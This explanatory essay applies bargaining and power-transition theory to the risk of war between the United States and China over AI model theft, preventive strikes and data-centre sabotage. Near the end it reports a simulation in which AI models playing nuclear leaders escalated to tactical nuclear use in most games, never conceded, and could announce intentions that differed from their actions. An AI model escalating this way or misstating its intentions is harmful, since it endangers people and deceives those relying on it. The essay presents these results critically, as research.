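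The difference comes from what happens when a state refuses an offer. In Fearon's model, as Powell describes it, one state presents the other with a fait accompli that becomes the new status quo unless the other goes to war to reverse it. With the costs in the last table, the leader would leave the challenger 0.25 before the leak and 0.40 after it, and would run a one in four risk of war both times. The challenger's old share of 0.30 doesn't affect these results, because the challenger can't keep that share by refusing.

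Disputes between the United States and China could take either form. If Beijing rejected an American proposal on chip exports, the existing rules would probably stay in place, as in Powell's model. A naval blockade of Taiwan would be closer to Fearon's model, because it would change the status quo before anyone could object.

*Peace, War, and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1994) shows that different plausible premises can support each of the usual claims: that equality prevents war, that inequality does, or that the balance of power makes no difference. Which claim is correct depends on which premises fit the case. Wagner thinks the two most important facts about a dispute are how many states have a stake in the outcome and whether a compromise would itself change the balance of power, and with it the chance that the parties keep to the deal.

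A dispute over AI is more complicated than Powell's model on both counts. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment used to produce them, so Washington and Beijing can't divide access to chips on their own. Chips also strengthen whoever receives them. A leader that tried to satisfy the challenger with chips would raise *p* as well as *q*, and might soon face another demand.

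Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examines this problem using territory. As long as each small concession makes the receiving state only slightly stronger, the two sides can avoid war through a series of concessions. The outcome depends on how much military advantage each piece of territory brings. If it brings little, the states settle into a rough balance, but if it brings a lot, the initially weaker state can lose nearly everything without a war.

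War becomes possible when one concession suddenly makes the recipient much more powerful, as when a state gains a foothold across a river. Suppose sending the challenger a batch of chips would raise its chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.70, perhaps because it would then have enough to automate its AI research. It could then insist on at least 0.60 of the benefits, leaving the leader with 0.40 at most. The leader can expect 0.45 by fighting now, so it might prefer war to handing over the chips. The leader would do better to offer something that doesn't strengthen the challenger, if the challenger wants any such thing.

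### Military power and political power

*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) reaches a conclusion close to Powell's by distinguishing two kinds of power. A state's military power is its chance of winning a war, and its political power is the share of the benefits that existing institutions give it in peacetime. In the simplest version of the model, the states can't renegotiate, and both learn the cost of war (anything from 0 to 1) before deciding whether to fight. The probability of war then equals the mismatch between the two kinds of power. A mismatch of 0.15 gives a 15 per cent risk of war, slightly above Powell's 12.75 per cent because the other state can't offer the challenger concessions.

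They also allow for wars that don't settle the dispute but change both military and political power. They find that, under some conditions, equal military power combined with unequal political power can make war more likely to start and, once started, more likely to continue. This resembles the position after a leak that brings military power close to equality but leaves the division of benefits unchanged.

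Herrera and colleagues compared their theory with data on 325 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2011. They used a state's share of the pair's troops to represent military power and its share of the pair's GDP to represent political power. Going from no mismatch between the two shares to the largest possible one multiplied the odds of a new conflict by between 8 and 12, depending on what else they controlled for. That works out at about 40 per cent higher odds for a mismatch of 0.15.

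They present these results as correlations, and there are reasons not to claim more. A government that expects to fight its neighbour recruits more soldiers, so the danger of war may cause the mismatch. The conflicts come from a database of militarized disputes, most of which stop well short of war. GDP is an odd measure of political power, since it also pays for weapons.

The measure gives no clear result for the United States and China, which the data exclude because they are not neighbours. China has about 2 million active troops and America 1.3 million, so China's share is 61 per cent. Its share of their combined GDP is 39 per cent at market exchange rates and 57 per cent after adjusting for price differences. The mismatch between its troop and GDP shares is therefore 0.22 or 0.04, depending on which GDP figure is used.

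### What is China's share?

Powell suggests that statistical studies of power and war may have contradicted one another partly because they neglected *q*. Parity would look safe in a sample where most equally powerful states split the benefits equally, and dangerous in one where most split them unequally. But Powell had no good way to measure *q* either. He noted that using one existing measure of how states value the status quo amounts to assuming that every pair splits the benefits evenly, if the states are indifferent to risk.

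Taiwan shows how hard the measurement is. The People's Republic has never governed the island, so its share of the territory is zero, but it has nearly all the diplomatic recognition. It took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the United States recognised it in 1979, and only about a dozen governments still recognise Taipei. An American official might count this recognition, and the absence of a formal declaration of independence, as a large share for Beijing, while a Chinese official might say that recognition is worth little without the island. The relevant *p* is also local, because China would be fighting close to its own coast.

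Access to chips looks easier to count. If the United States has nine times China's computing power, China has a tenth of their combined total. But Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers suggests that it cares more about avoiding dependence on American suppliers than about how many chips it has. The chips China makes itself are also part of its power, and are not a benefit the United States could withdraw.

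The answer is different again for technical standards, the shared rules that let equipment from different makers work together. Each national member of the International Organization for Standardization has one vote, so the United States and China are formally equal, but the companies that send experts and own patents have much of the real influence. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, headed the UN's telecommunications agency from 2015 to 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him. Neither appointment is strong evidence of whose technology the rest of the world ended up using.

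Combining China's shares of the three issues requires weights, and people can disagree about those even if they agree on every fact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has 0.1 of what is at stake over Taiwan, 0.2 over chips and 0.5 over standards. If Taiwan gets 70 per cent of the weight, chips 20 and standards 10, China's overall share is 0.16. Swapping the weights on Taiwan and standards makes it 0.40. If China has a 0.45 chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of 0.10 from fighting, it can expect 0.35 from war, so it would prefer war under the first weighting and peace under the second.

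Whether Beijing would rather fight depends on how much it cares about each issue, which Washington has to guess before it can make an adequate offer. This uncertainty works much like uncertainty about the cost of war. Chinese officials have reason to exaggerate how much they care about an issue, so American officials have reason to discount what they say.

Retaliation for a leak can also lower *q*. Both sides were content after the leak when the challenger's share of 0.45 matched its new power. If the leader retaliates with trade restrictions that cut this share to 0.33, the challenger will prefer to fight, because it can expect 0.35 from a war. Restrictions on chips might be safer than restrictions on other trade, because they would also make the stolen model less useful. If they lowered the challenger's chance of winning to 0.40, it could expect only 0.30 from a war and would accept a share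 of 0.33.

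## Preventive war by a leader that is losing its lead

Powell's model leaves out preventive war, because power stays fixed while the two states bargain. In reality, power can shift, and a leader may doubt that any deal will last, because the challenger can demand a better one once it is stronger. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars are usually preventive.

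### Copeland's declining leader

Copeland calls the argument dynamic differentials theory. The differentials are the gaps in military power between great powers, and they are dynamic because leaders care about where a gap is heading as well as its size. Copeland assumes that states want security and can't be sure what their rivals will want in future. On those assumptions, a dominant military power in decline is the state most likely to start a major war, especially if its leaders think the decline will be deep and inevitable.

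How dominant a declining leader must be before it attacks depends on the number of great powers. If there are several, it may end up fighting most of them, so it needs marked military superiority. If there are only two, rough equality can be enough, and Copeland thinks even the weaker one might sometimes attack. The United States and China look closer to the two-power case, so on this theory an American government would not need a large lead to be dangerous.

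Leaders judge how far they will fall partly by their economic power and their potential power, which includes population and natural resources. A state whose army is falling behind can rearm if its economy is larger than its rival's, but a state with the better army and a smaller base does not have that option. Germany in 1914 had perhaps the best army in Europe, but Russia had about two and a half times its population and was industrialising fast.

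Copeland finds that Germany started both world wars only after its leaders saw that it was declining, and that a declining great power also brought on each of the seven pre-1900 major wars in Copeland's book. Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all fought when they were about equal, which fits Copeland's condition for war in a system with two great powers. In the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline set off each of the main crises.

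Historians would dispute much of this. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility for 1914 across several governments, although Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Most accounts of 1939 give more weight to Hitler's racial ideology and ambitions in the east than to fear of decline. He set out those ideas in the 1920s, when Germany had little military power to lose. Fear of decline may explain his timing better than his aims. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its relative strength would fall after that.

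Studying only wars also cannot show how often declining states start them. Even if a declining state began every major war, most declining states might still have stayed at peace.

### Why the challenger waits

Copeland sees no reason for a rising state to attack when it could win more easily by waiting. Kim and Morrow built a mathematical model of that choice, and the lecture notes *War and Power* work through a version of it.

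The challenger can demand a larger share of whatever the two states are contesting, and the leader can yield or fight. If it yields, its share shrinks every year, because it must keep handing over whatever the challenger could expect to win by fighting at that point. If it fights, it suffers the losses of a war but fixes its expected share at today's odds of winning.

Suppose the shift takes twenty years. The leader could expect to keep 65 per cent of the total by fighting in year 0, 50 per cent in year 10 and 35 per cent in year 20, and a war would cost it as much as losing the whole total for nine months. In year 10, with ten years left, resisting is worth

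10 × 0.50 − 0.75 = 4.25 years of the total.

If the leader yields, its share falls from 50 to 35 per cent over ten years. The average is 42.5 per cent, so yielding is also worth 4.25. The leader should therefore resist any challenge before year 10 and yield to any challenge after it. The table shows how this date changes with the losses from war and the speed of the decline.

| Cost of war to the leader, in months of the total | Leader yields from, if its expected share falls from 57.5% to 42.5% | Leader yields from, if it falls from 65% to 35% |
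|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
| 9 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
| 18 | The start | Year 6 |
| 36 | The start | The start |

The challenger is better off waiting for that date, because afterwards it gets the same share without the losses of a war. It has a reason to fight earlier only if its present share is so small that it would lose more by waiting than by fighting. The leader, by contrast, gains less from fighting the longer it waits. In the nine-month example with the faster decline, fighting beats yielding by 2.25 years of the total in year 0 and has no advantage in year 10.

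Parity has no special role here. Kim and Morrow note that a predictable shift should affect the challenger's demands in the same way whether it brings the challenger to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the leader's strength. Their finding that a more cautious leader would usually resist for longer is less certain, because *War and Power* uses a different and equally reasonable formula for the leader's preferences and mostly gets the opposite result.

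Kim and Morrow doubt that governments ever choose a long and bloody war. They think big wars begin as small ones that other powers join, as when Austria attacked Serbia in 1914. A government that bombed a data centre might believe it was in the top row of the table and later discover that it was in the bottom row.

The losses a state expects from a war also depend on its plan for fighting it. Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers and argues that the declining state's military strategy largely determines whether they end in war. A state that plans to win quickly by manoeuvre is more likely to attack than one that expects to wear its enemy down. A leader whose AI seemed able to shut down a rival's military networks in an afternoon might think it could win quickly.

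### Slow shifts and brief ones

Bargaining theorists had mostly linked preventive war to large, sudden shifts in power. Krainin (2015) showed that a slow shift can also cause preventive war if it persists, though the war may come only after a delay.

Suppose, for example, that the challenger's chance of winning everything in a war rises by 0.03 a year, from 0.30 now to 0.60 in ten years. Each side would lose 0.05 of the total by fighting, whoever won, and both value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 of the total.

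The best it could hope for from peace is to keep everything for ten years and then give the challenger what it could win by force, which would be 0.55. The first ten years are worth 26 per cent of the total and the years after that 74 per cent, so peace is worth at most

0.26 + 0.74 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59.

The leader prefers war even to this very generous version of peace because it expects the shift to continue. If the shift stopped after a year, the same calculation would give 0.73, and the leader would have no reason to fight.

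A single stolen model gives the challenger a sudden gain that soon fades, the opposite of Krainin's slow and persistent shift. On the figures used earlier, the leader would regain its old lead in about seven months. Those months are worth less than 2 per cent of the total, so the leader should put up with almost anything during them rather than lose 5 per cent of it in a war. Repeated thefts, or stolen methods that permanently improve the challenger's own research, look much more like the shift Krainin describes.

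After a one-off theft, the challenger that stole the AI, rather than the leader, is about to see its position get worse. Suppose the stolen copy raises the challenger's chance of winning a war from 0.30 to 0.45 for seven months, and the challenger holds 0.30 of the benefits. It can expect 0.40 from a war now. The leader could offer it that much, but once ahead again, the leader could threaten war and take back some of the concession. The challenger might therefore want to fight while its advantage lasts. But seven months is very little time to plan a major war around unfamiliar software, and the motive disappears if AI adds only a few percentage points to the chance of winning.

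### Declining powers that did not attack

In a 2011 article in *International Security*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost its place in the ranking of economies. In at least 11 cases, and perhaps as many as 15, the declining power retrenched, cutting its spending or its commitments abroad. Six of those 15 later regained their old rank, and none of the powers that refused to retrench did.

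This is good evidence that decline does not usually lead to a preventive attack. It is a less direct test of Copeland's theory, because many of the 18 were never militarily dominant, and leaders need not expect ruin when their state drops a place in the economic rankings. Those expectations matter more than the rankings, but they are hard to establish afterwards. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a statistical study, criticizes measures based only on observed power for the same reason.

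The type of government may matter too. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) found that authoritarian states that were losing their lead had generally preferred preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies tended to accommodate democratic challengers and look for allies against authoritarian ones.

Since then, the United States has invaded Iraq (in 2003), and Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear sites (in June 2025). Neither target was a rising great power, so Schweller's finding may still hold in its original form. But few democracies have ever been declining leaders, and these attacks suggest that voters will accept preventive force against a weak target. The finding gives some reason to doubt that the United States would attack China, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese attack on the United States because China is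 not a democracy.

### Would a leak look like that kind of decline?

Copeland's conditions for preventive war fit a leak of AI capability rather badly. One condition is that the leader's decline is deep. A leader that has lost its edge in models but still has about nine times the challenger's chips is like a state with a weakening army and a large economy, and it can expect to recover. Its decline would look deep only if AI multiplied every other kind of power and the challenger was already ahead in those other kinds.

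The leader may see its decline as inevitable if it concludes that it can't stop its rival from obtaining each new model within weeks. But it would presumably try better security before going to war, since guarding a building and vetting its staff costs far less. Germany in 1914 had no comparable way to stop Russia's population from growing.

Large, sudden shifts in power usually result from government decisions. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the fast growth of Germany and Japan in the 1980s, which never alarmed Washington, with an Iranian decision to build a bomb, which would transform Iran's position even if its economy were shrinking. A decision to steal a frontier model is similar, because it could suddenly make a state much more powerful whether or not its economy was growing.

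The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a stronger state can deter a weaker one from building a new weapon by threatening to attack, provided it can detect the effort. If it can't, the weaker state may try to finish the weapon in secret, and the stronger state may attack on suspicion. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the suspected weapons did not exist. A stolen model is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, so the leading state could similarly attack over a suspected theft that never happened.

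An attack would also have to undo the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an inexpensive drive, so the attacker could not find and bomb every copy. It could destroy the chips that run the model, which China would struggle to replace quickly because Huawei makes so few. But destroying them would set back China's whole AI industry, including the parts that owed nothing to theft, and the Chinese government would surely treat the attack as an act of war.

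The leader's motive for attacking is therefore probably strongest before a leak. In the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios and judged that war was unlikely in all of them. But they thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. A state with such a monopoly would know that the technology worked, and might have new weapons to attack with. Once a rival had a working copy, the state would have no monopoly left to protect.

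### When the lagging state has the motive

A challenger can be the declining state even if its own AI is improving. If AI began to speed up the leader's research, the challenger might conclude that it would soon be at the leader's mercy. Under Copeland's theory, a second-ranked power in that position could attack if there are only two great powers.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a similar point to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, and if states put their survival first, China has a strong reason to use force before the race ends. The argument is persuasive against anyone who assumes a rival will understand the stakes and still do nothing.

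Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 to make this danger a source of stability. Each state would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance or to escape the owner's control. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think something like it is already emerging.

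Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal the same year, and the comparison with nuclear deterrence does seem weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, on its own judgement that a rival's research had gone too far, and the rival might sincerely disagree. The state would also have to expect the sabotage to work. If it expected to lose its best chance as the rival dispersed its chips, it would be tempted to act early, on weaker evidence.

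*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND initiative, rejects threats of preventive war as a basis for stability and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mueller has since developed the idea of resilience further. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

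Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND study's advice to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack on a few of them would achieve little. That should make an attack less tempting, but it would also deprive a lagging state of its means of stopping a runaway leader. People who fear domination more than war may therefore think the advice is bad.

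A lagging state can act only if it sees the danger in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, expects China to follow American progress closely, because American projects are probably not secure enough to keep it out. It also notes, however, that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, Beijing might not react until very late.

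Theft and sabotage are partly substitutes. A challenger that can copy the leader's best model every few months has much less reason to bomb the data center where the next one is being trained. If the leader then fixed its security just as its research was speeding up, the challenger would lose its easiest way to keep up when falling behind looked most dangerous. Better security could therefore raise the risk of an attack for a time, though this doesn't justify leaving security weak, since the thefts carry risks of their own.

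### How likely is such a war?

By Clark's account, Burdette and Demelash think the risk of preventive war depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to panic.

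In this account, the risk of preventive war depends as much on what officials believe about AI as on the technology itself, so informing governments about AI could raise that risk. Clark points out that the officials who understand how powerful AI might become are also the ones most likely to consider an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control of it but also less likely to start a war over it.

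That protection may not last. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins. They think a government would be most likely to take extreme risks if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself faster and faster. They also doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and since both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, bombing data centres could do far more harm than it prevented.

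War may more plausibly start from an existing quarrel. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to turn into a war. A government that would never attack a rival's data centres might still take a harder line over Taiwan because it feared falling behind. A war that began this way would fit Kim and Morrow's picture of small conflicts that grow, and historians might never agree on whether to call it preventive.

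### Simulated crises

No government has faced this choice over AI, but Payne (2026) tried to simulate something like it in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

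In every game with a rising and a declining power, Payne found reasoning about the need to act before the balance of power shifted, and he counts this as support for power transition theory. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the tournament's 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

These results are weak evidence about governments. The instructions told the declining power that backing down would set off challenges around the world, and told the rising one that failure would confirm its subordination. One model justified its aggression by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Models trained on decades of writing about the Cold War and power transitions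 would probably have produced some of this language anyway.

The sample is also small. At most six games used a power transition scenario, and Payne accepts that 21 games in total are too few for firm statistics. Results also varied greatly with the model and with whether there was a deadline. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

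## What the statistics of war show

Political scientists can also test these theories against about two centuries of real conflicts. Recent studies mostly link equal power with conflict rather than peace, but the link is weak, and some studies find none. Few of the cases involve great powers, and fewer still involve a sudden change in strength.

### Pairs, years and disputes

Most researchers use a table where each row is one pair of countries in one year, or a *dyad-year*, as the textbook chapter *Dyadic Models of Conflict* explains. Argentina and Chile have one row for 1978 and another for 1979. One column shows whether the pair began a conflict that year, and another shows the power ratio, usually the weaker state's CINC score divided by the stronger one's. Other columns cover other possible causes of conflict. The template in peacesciencer, a software package for building these tables,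 includes land borders, defence pacts, democracy, wealth and the time since the pair's last dispute. The researcher then estimates how the odds of conflict change with the power ratio when the other possible causes stay the same.

Wars are too rare for most statistical work. The standard list has 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). Researchers therefore often study militarized disputes, which are more common but still unusual. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) used Cold War data on pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. Counting each pair once per year, disputes began in 892 of 27,737 cases, or 3.2 per cent, so a forecast of peace in every case would have been right 97 per cent of the time.

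*Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) defines militarized disputes as overt, so neither the secret theft of an AI model nor secret sabotage in reply would count. Datasets of such disputes therefore can't show how often espionage leads to covert retaliation, which may be the most likely response to a theft.

Using data from 1816 to 2014, *The Balance of Power and War* finds that unequal pairs of states fight less, as power transition theorists expect. It also finds that a state is more likely to start a conflict the stronger it is relative to its opponent, as balance-of-power theorists expect. Both results can be true, though the textbook leaves them as a puzzle. Suppose equal pairs have ten conflicts per thousand dyad-years, with each side starting five, while unequal pairs have six, of which the stronger state starts four and the weaker two. The unequal pairs fight less overall, even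 though the stronger state in them starts more of the conflicts than the weaker one.

Both effects are tiny. In the analysis of who starts conflicts, a challenger that rises from 60 per cent of the leader's strength to equality has about 4 per cent higher odds of starting one, and the leader's odds fall by about as much. A challenger's annual chance of 1 in 100 would become 1.04 in 100. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by 23.

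### From the whole system to pairs of states

The first influential statistical test treated the great powers as a group. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey, in a 1972 study covering 1820 to 1965, measured how concentrated power was among them. For *n* great powers, a standard index of concentration is

√((sum of squared shares − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)),

which is 0 if they are all equal and 1 if one of them has everything. If one of five powers has 40 per cent of their combined capability and the others have 15 per cent each, the index is 0.25.

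Singer and colleagues compared the concentration of power with the amount of war the great powers fought in each five-year period. In the nineteenth century there was less war when power was spread evenly, as the parity school predicts, but in the twentieth there was less when it was concentrated, as the preponderance school predicts. Governments may have begun to behave differently around 1900, but each century has only about fifteen periods, and the two world wars dominate the twentieth-century results. The index also measures concentration across the whole group, so it doesn't indicate whether the leader's closest rival is its enemy or its ally.

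Studies of pairs can make that distinction, but they did not settle the argument quickly. Powell noted in 1996 that Siverson and Tennefoss had found an even distribution of power more stable, while Kim and Moul had found preponderance more stable.

In 1976, Erich Weede suggested that only a power advantage of about ten to one substantially reduces the risk of war. He tested this on neighbouring Asian states in the 1950s and 1960s, whose conflicts of interest he expected to be especially hard to reconcile. The data mostly fitted the claim, but the result was statistically significant only in combination with other explanatory variables.

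If Weede was right, losing an overwhelming lead matters more than crossing the 80 per cent line. Only one of the hypothetical challengers considered earlier starts at a ten-to-one disadvantage. It has 40 per cent of the leader's other strengths, in a world where AI multiplies everything else. A theft would raise its power from 10 to 40 per cent of the leader's, which is still well below parity but outside the only range that Weede thought was much safer.

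*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) extended the test to the outbreak of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. In simple comparisons, allies seemed more likely to fight each other than other pairs did. Once Bremer controlled for the other factors, including whether the states were neighbours, allies were less likely to fight. The simple comparison was misleading because neighbours often form alliances and also have more to fight about.

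Bremer then ranked the conditions that make a pair prone to war:

1. The two states are neighbours.
2. They are not allies.
3. Neither has a more advanced economy.
4. Neither is democratic.
5. Neither is overwhelmingly stronger.
6. At least one is a major power.

A leak can change the fifth condition at once, but it can change the others only slowly, if at all. That condition concerns overwhelming superiority, so it gives little reason to think that a challenger with 100 per cent of the leader's strength is more dangerous than one with 50 per cent. Oneal and Russett, in *The Kantian Peace*, likewise found that a predominance of power reduced disputes between 1885 and 1992, although they emphasised democracy, trade and international organisations more.

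### Great powers in a quarrel

Few of the pairs of states in these studies resemble the United States and China. If eight of the world's 200 states are great powers, they form 28 of its 19,900 pairs, or about one in 700. An average over all pairs could therefore be accurate but still be wrong for pairs of great powers.

Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, thought that earlier tests had distorted both the parity and preponderance theories. Researchers had mixed ordinary balances of power with nuclear "balances of terror", neglected geography and alliances, and ignored governments too politically weak to use their countries' resources. After correcting for these problems, Moul found very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers in a dispute.

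Moul's result is the most relevant one for power transition theorists, and it is hard for the other school to explain away. But Moul compared states that were already in a dispute, and equality might also affect how often disputes begin. Suppose unequal great powers have 40 disputes and 10 per cent become wars, while equal ones have 20 disputes and 20 per cent become wars. A dispute between equals is then twice as likely to end in war, but each group fights four wars.

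Moul's comparison may still be the right one after a leak. If the leader has discovered the theft and threatened the challenger with force, the two states are already in a dispute, and what matters is whether it escalates. The corrections are a bigger problem because each one requires judgement. There have been so few great-power wars that deciding one government was politically incapable, or that one ally would not have helped, can noticeably change the result.

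### Growth without anyone else's decline

A study that records only the power ratio between two states treats all equally matched pairs alike, whether or not they can fight each other. Two small islands on opposite sides of the world may be equal in power and have no means of fighting each other. Germany and Russia were also roughly equal in 1914, but they had millions of soldiers within reach of a common border.

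Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) compared conflict between states to gravity, which is stronger between large bodies and weaker over long distances. Larger and more powerful states have more ability to fight and more reasons to do so. Hegre argued that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor in statistical studies of pairs of states, and that most researchers had not properly accounted for size. Unequal pairs still appeared less prone to conflict, but the risk rose if one state became more powerful while the other stayed the same.

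A simple formula shows how these two findings fit together. Let *L* be the leader's strength and *C* the challenger's, and suppose

odds of conflict = constant × (*L* × *C*)^0.4 × (*C*/*L*)^0.2.

The first bracket makes conflict more likely as either state grows, and the second makes it more likely as the challenger approaches the leader's strength. The exponents are invented, but the directions of both effects match what Hegre found.

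| What happens | Leader's strength | Challenger's strength | Challenger as a percentage of the leader | Odds of conflict compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Challenger grows to match the leader | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1.36 |
| Leader declines to the challenger's level | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Leader pulls further ahead | 167 | 60 | 36% | 1.11 |
| Challenger catches up, then leader restores its lead | 167 | 100 | 60% | 1.50 |

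The second and third rows both end in equality, but the odds of war rise in the second and fall in the third. A theft is like the second row, because the victim keeps its own model and loses none of its strength. When the challenger grows, both brackets raise the risk. When the leader grows, they partly cancel out, because its greater strength raises the risk while the wider gap lowers it. A leader that responded to a theft by rapidly increasing its own strength could restore the old ratio and still end up in the most dangerous row.

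This argument calls for caution because researchers mostly compare large countries with small ones, which differ in much besides power. Large countries tend to have more neighbours, longer trade routes and more allies to defend. A state that copies an AI model does not suddenly acquire any of these.

A re-analysis of Jessica Weeks's study of dictatorships supports this caution. In the original model, conflict was more likely when either the initiator or the target had greater military capability, with coefficients of 5.2 and 6.3. *Taking Dyads Seriously* re-estimated the model with a method that accounts for each state's general tendency to start or attract conflict. The initiator's coefficient fell to 0.04, with a standard error of 0.39, and the target's turned negative. The change shows how hard it is to tell whether powerful states fight because they are powerful, but it doesn't refute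 Hegre, who used different data. A state's power also changes so slowly that the method may have attributed power's real effect to the state's general tendency.

### Why neighbours are often equal

El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969. Both had left the Spanish Empire in 1821, and they had never settled all of their border. They were also small, poor and similar in strength. In a dataset, their war would count as a conflict near parity, but the border dispute may have done more to cause it.

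Gibler thinks the conditions in which states become independent explain the whole statistical link between parity and disputes. New states tend to appear in geographic clusters and then develop in similar ways, so neighbours often have similar capabilities. The conditions in which they became independent can also leave them with something to fight about. Gibler tested several indicators of those conditions in data from 1816 to 2001, and controlling for any one of them removed any relationship between parity and disputes. Parity had no relationship with wars either.

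Gibler credits fellow political scientist Marc Hutchison with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions. That alone doesn't show that unequal pairs are more likely to fight, because most pairs are unequal. If 95 per cent of pairs were unequal and accounted for 80 per cent of wars, the 5 per cent that were equal would account for the other 20 per cent, and an equal pair would be nearly five times as likely to fight as an unequal one.

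*Taking Dyads Seriously* also re-estimated Gibler's model, because ordinary methods treat dyad-years (pairs of countries in a given year) as independent. One war can then count several times, as in Organski and Kugler's table. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, it soon faced a coalition of more than thirty countries, and its conflict with each could count as a separate observation.

| Study | Measure | Original coefficient (standard error) | New coefficient (standard error) |
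|---|---|---|---|
| Gibler | Current parity | −0.77 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Gibler | Parity when the states entered the system | 2.03 (0.62) | −0.22 (0.08) |
| Reiter and Stam | Stronger state's power divided by the weaker's | −0.32 (0.03) | −0.11 (0.01) |

A positive coefficient means that disputes increase as the measure rises. The two columns use different scales, so comparing their signs and standard errors is more informative than comparing the sizes of their coefficients. Gibler's finding that current parity has no clear effect held up well, but his explanation held up less well, because parity at entry changed from predicting more disputes to predicting slightly fewer.

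The last row, from a 2003 study by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, shows the opposite. More unequal pairs had fewer disputes even with the new method, and the estimate shrank by only about a quarter relative to the effect of sharing a border. The better method therefore didn't resolve the disagreement between studies, which also depends on what each researcher controls for. Gibler's model controls for rivalry, which would hide part of parity's effect if equal states are more likely to become rivals.

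### Is the ratio measuring power?

In the 1970s Iceland, which has no army, forced Britain to accept a 200-mile fishing zone by sending patrol boats to cut British trawlers' nets. The Royal Navy was far stronger, but Iceland cared more about cod and could threaten to close a NATO base. Measures of national power such as steel production leave out both of these advantages, so nobody could have used them to predict the result.

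Such cases seem to be common enough to be a problem for the whole literature. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes and found it barely better than random guessing. If the ratio predicts outcomes so poorly, it may also be a poor measure of what governments expected when they decided whether to fight, and a real effect of parity could be almost invisible in the data.

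Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. They used past disputes to find which combinations of population, steel and soldiers went with victory, rather than giving each equal weight. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the ratio. It also usually improved the fit when it replaced the ratio in models from 18 other studies that had used power as a control.

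It also changed a conclusion about when states fight. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues and found, contrary to the original, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the least benefits had a preponderance of power. This fits Powell's argument about mismatches between power and benefits better than it fits either traditional school. It also suggests that the danger of conflict keeps growing after a challenger reaches parity, if the challenger has the smaller share of the benefits.

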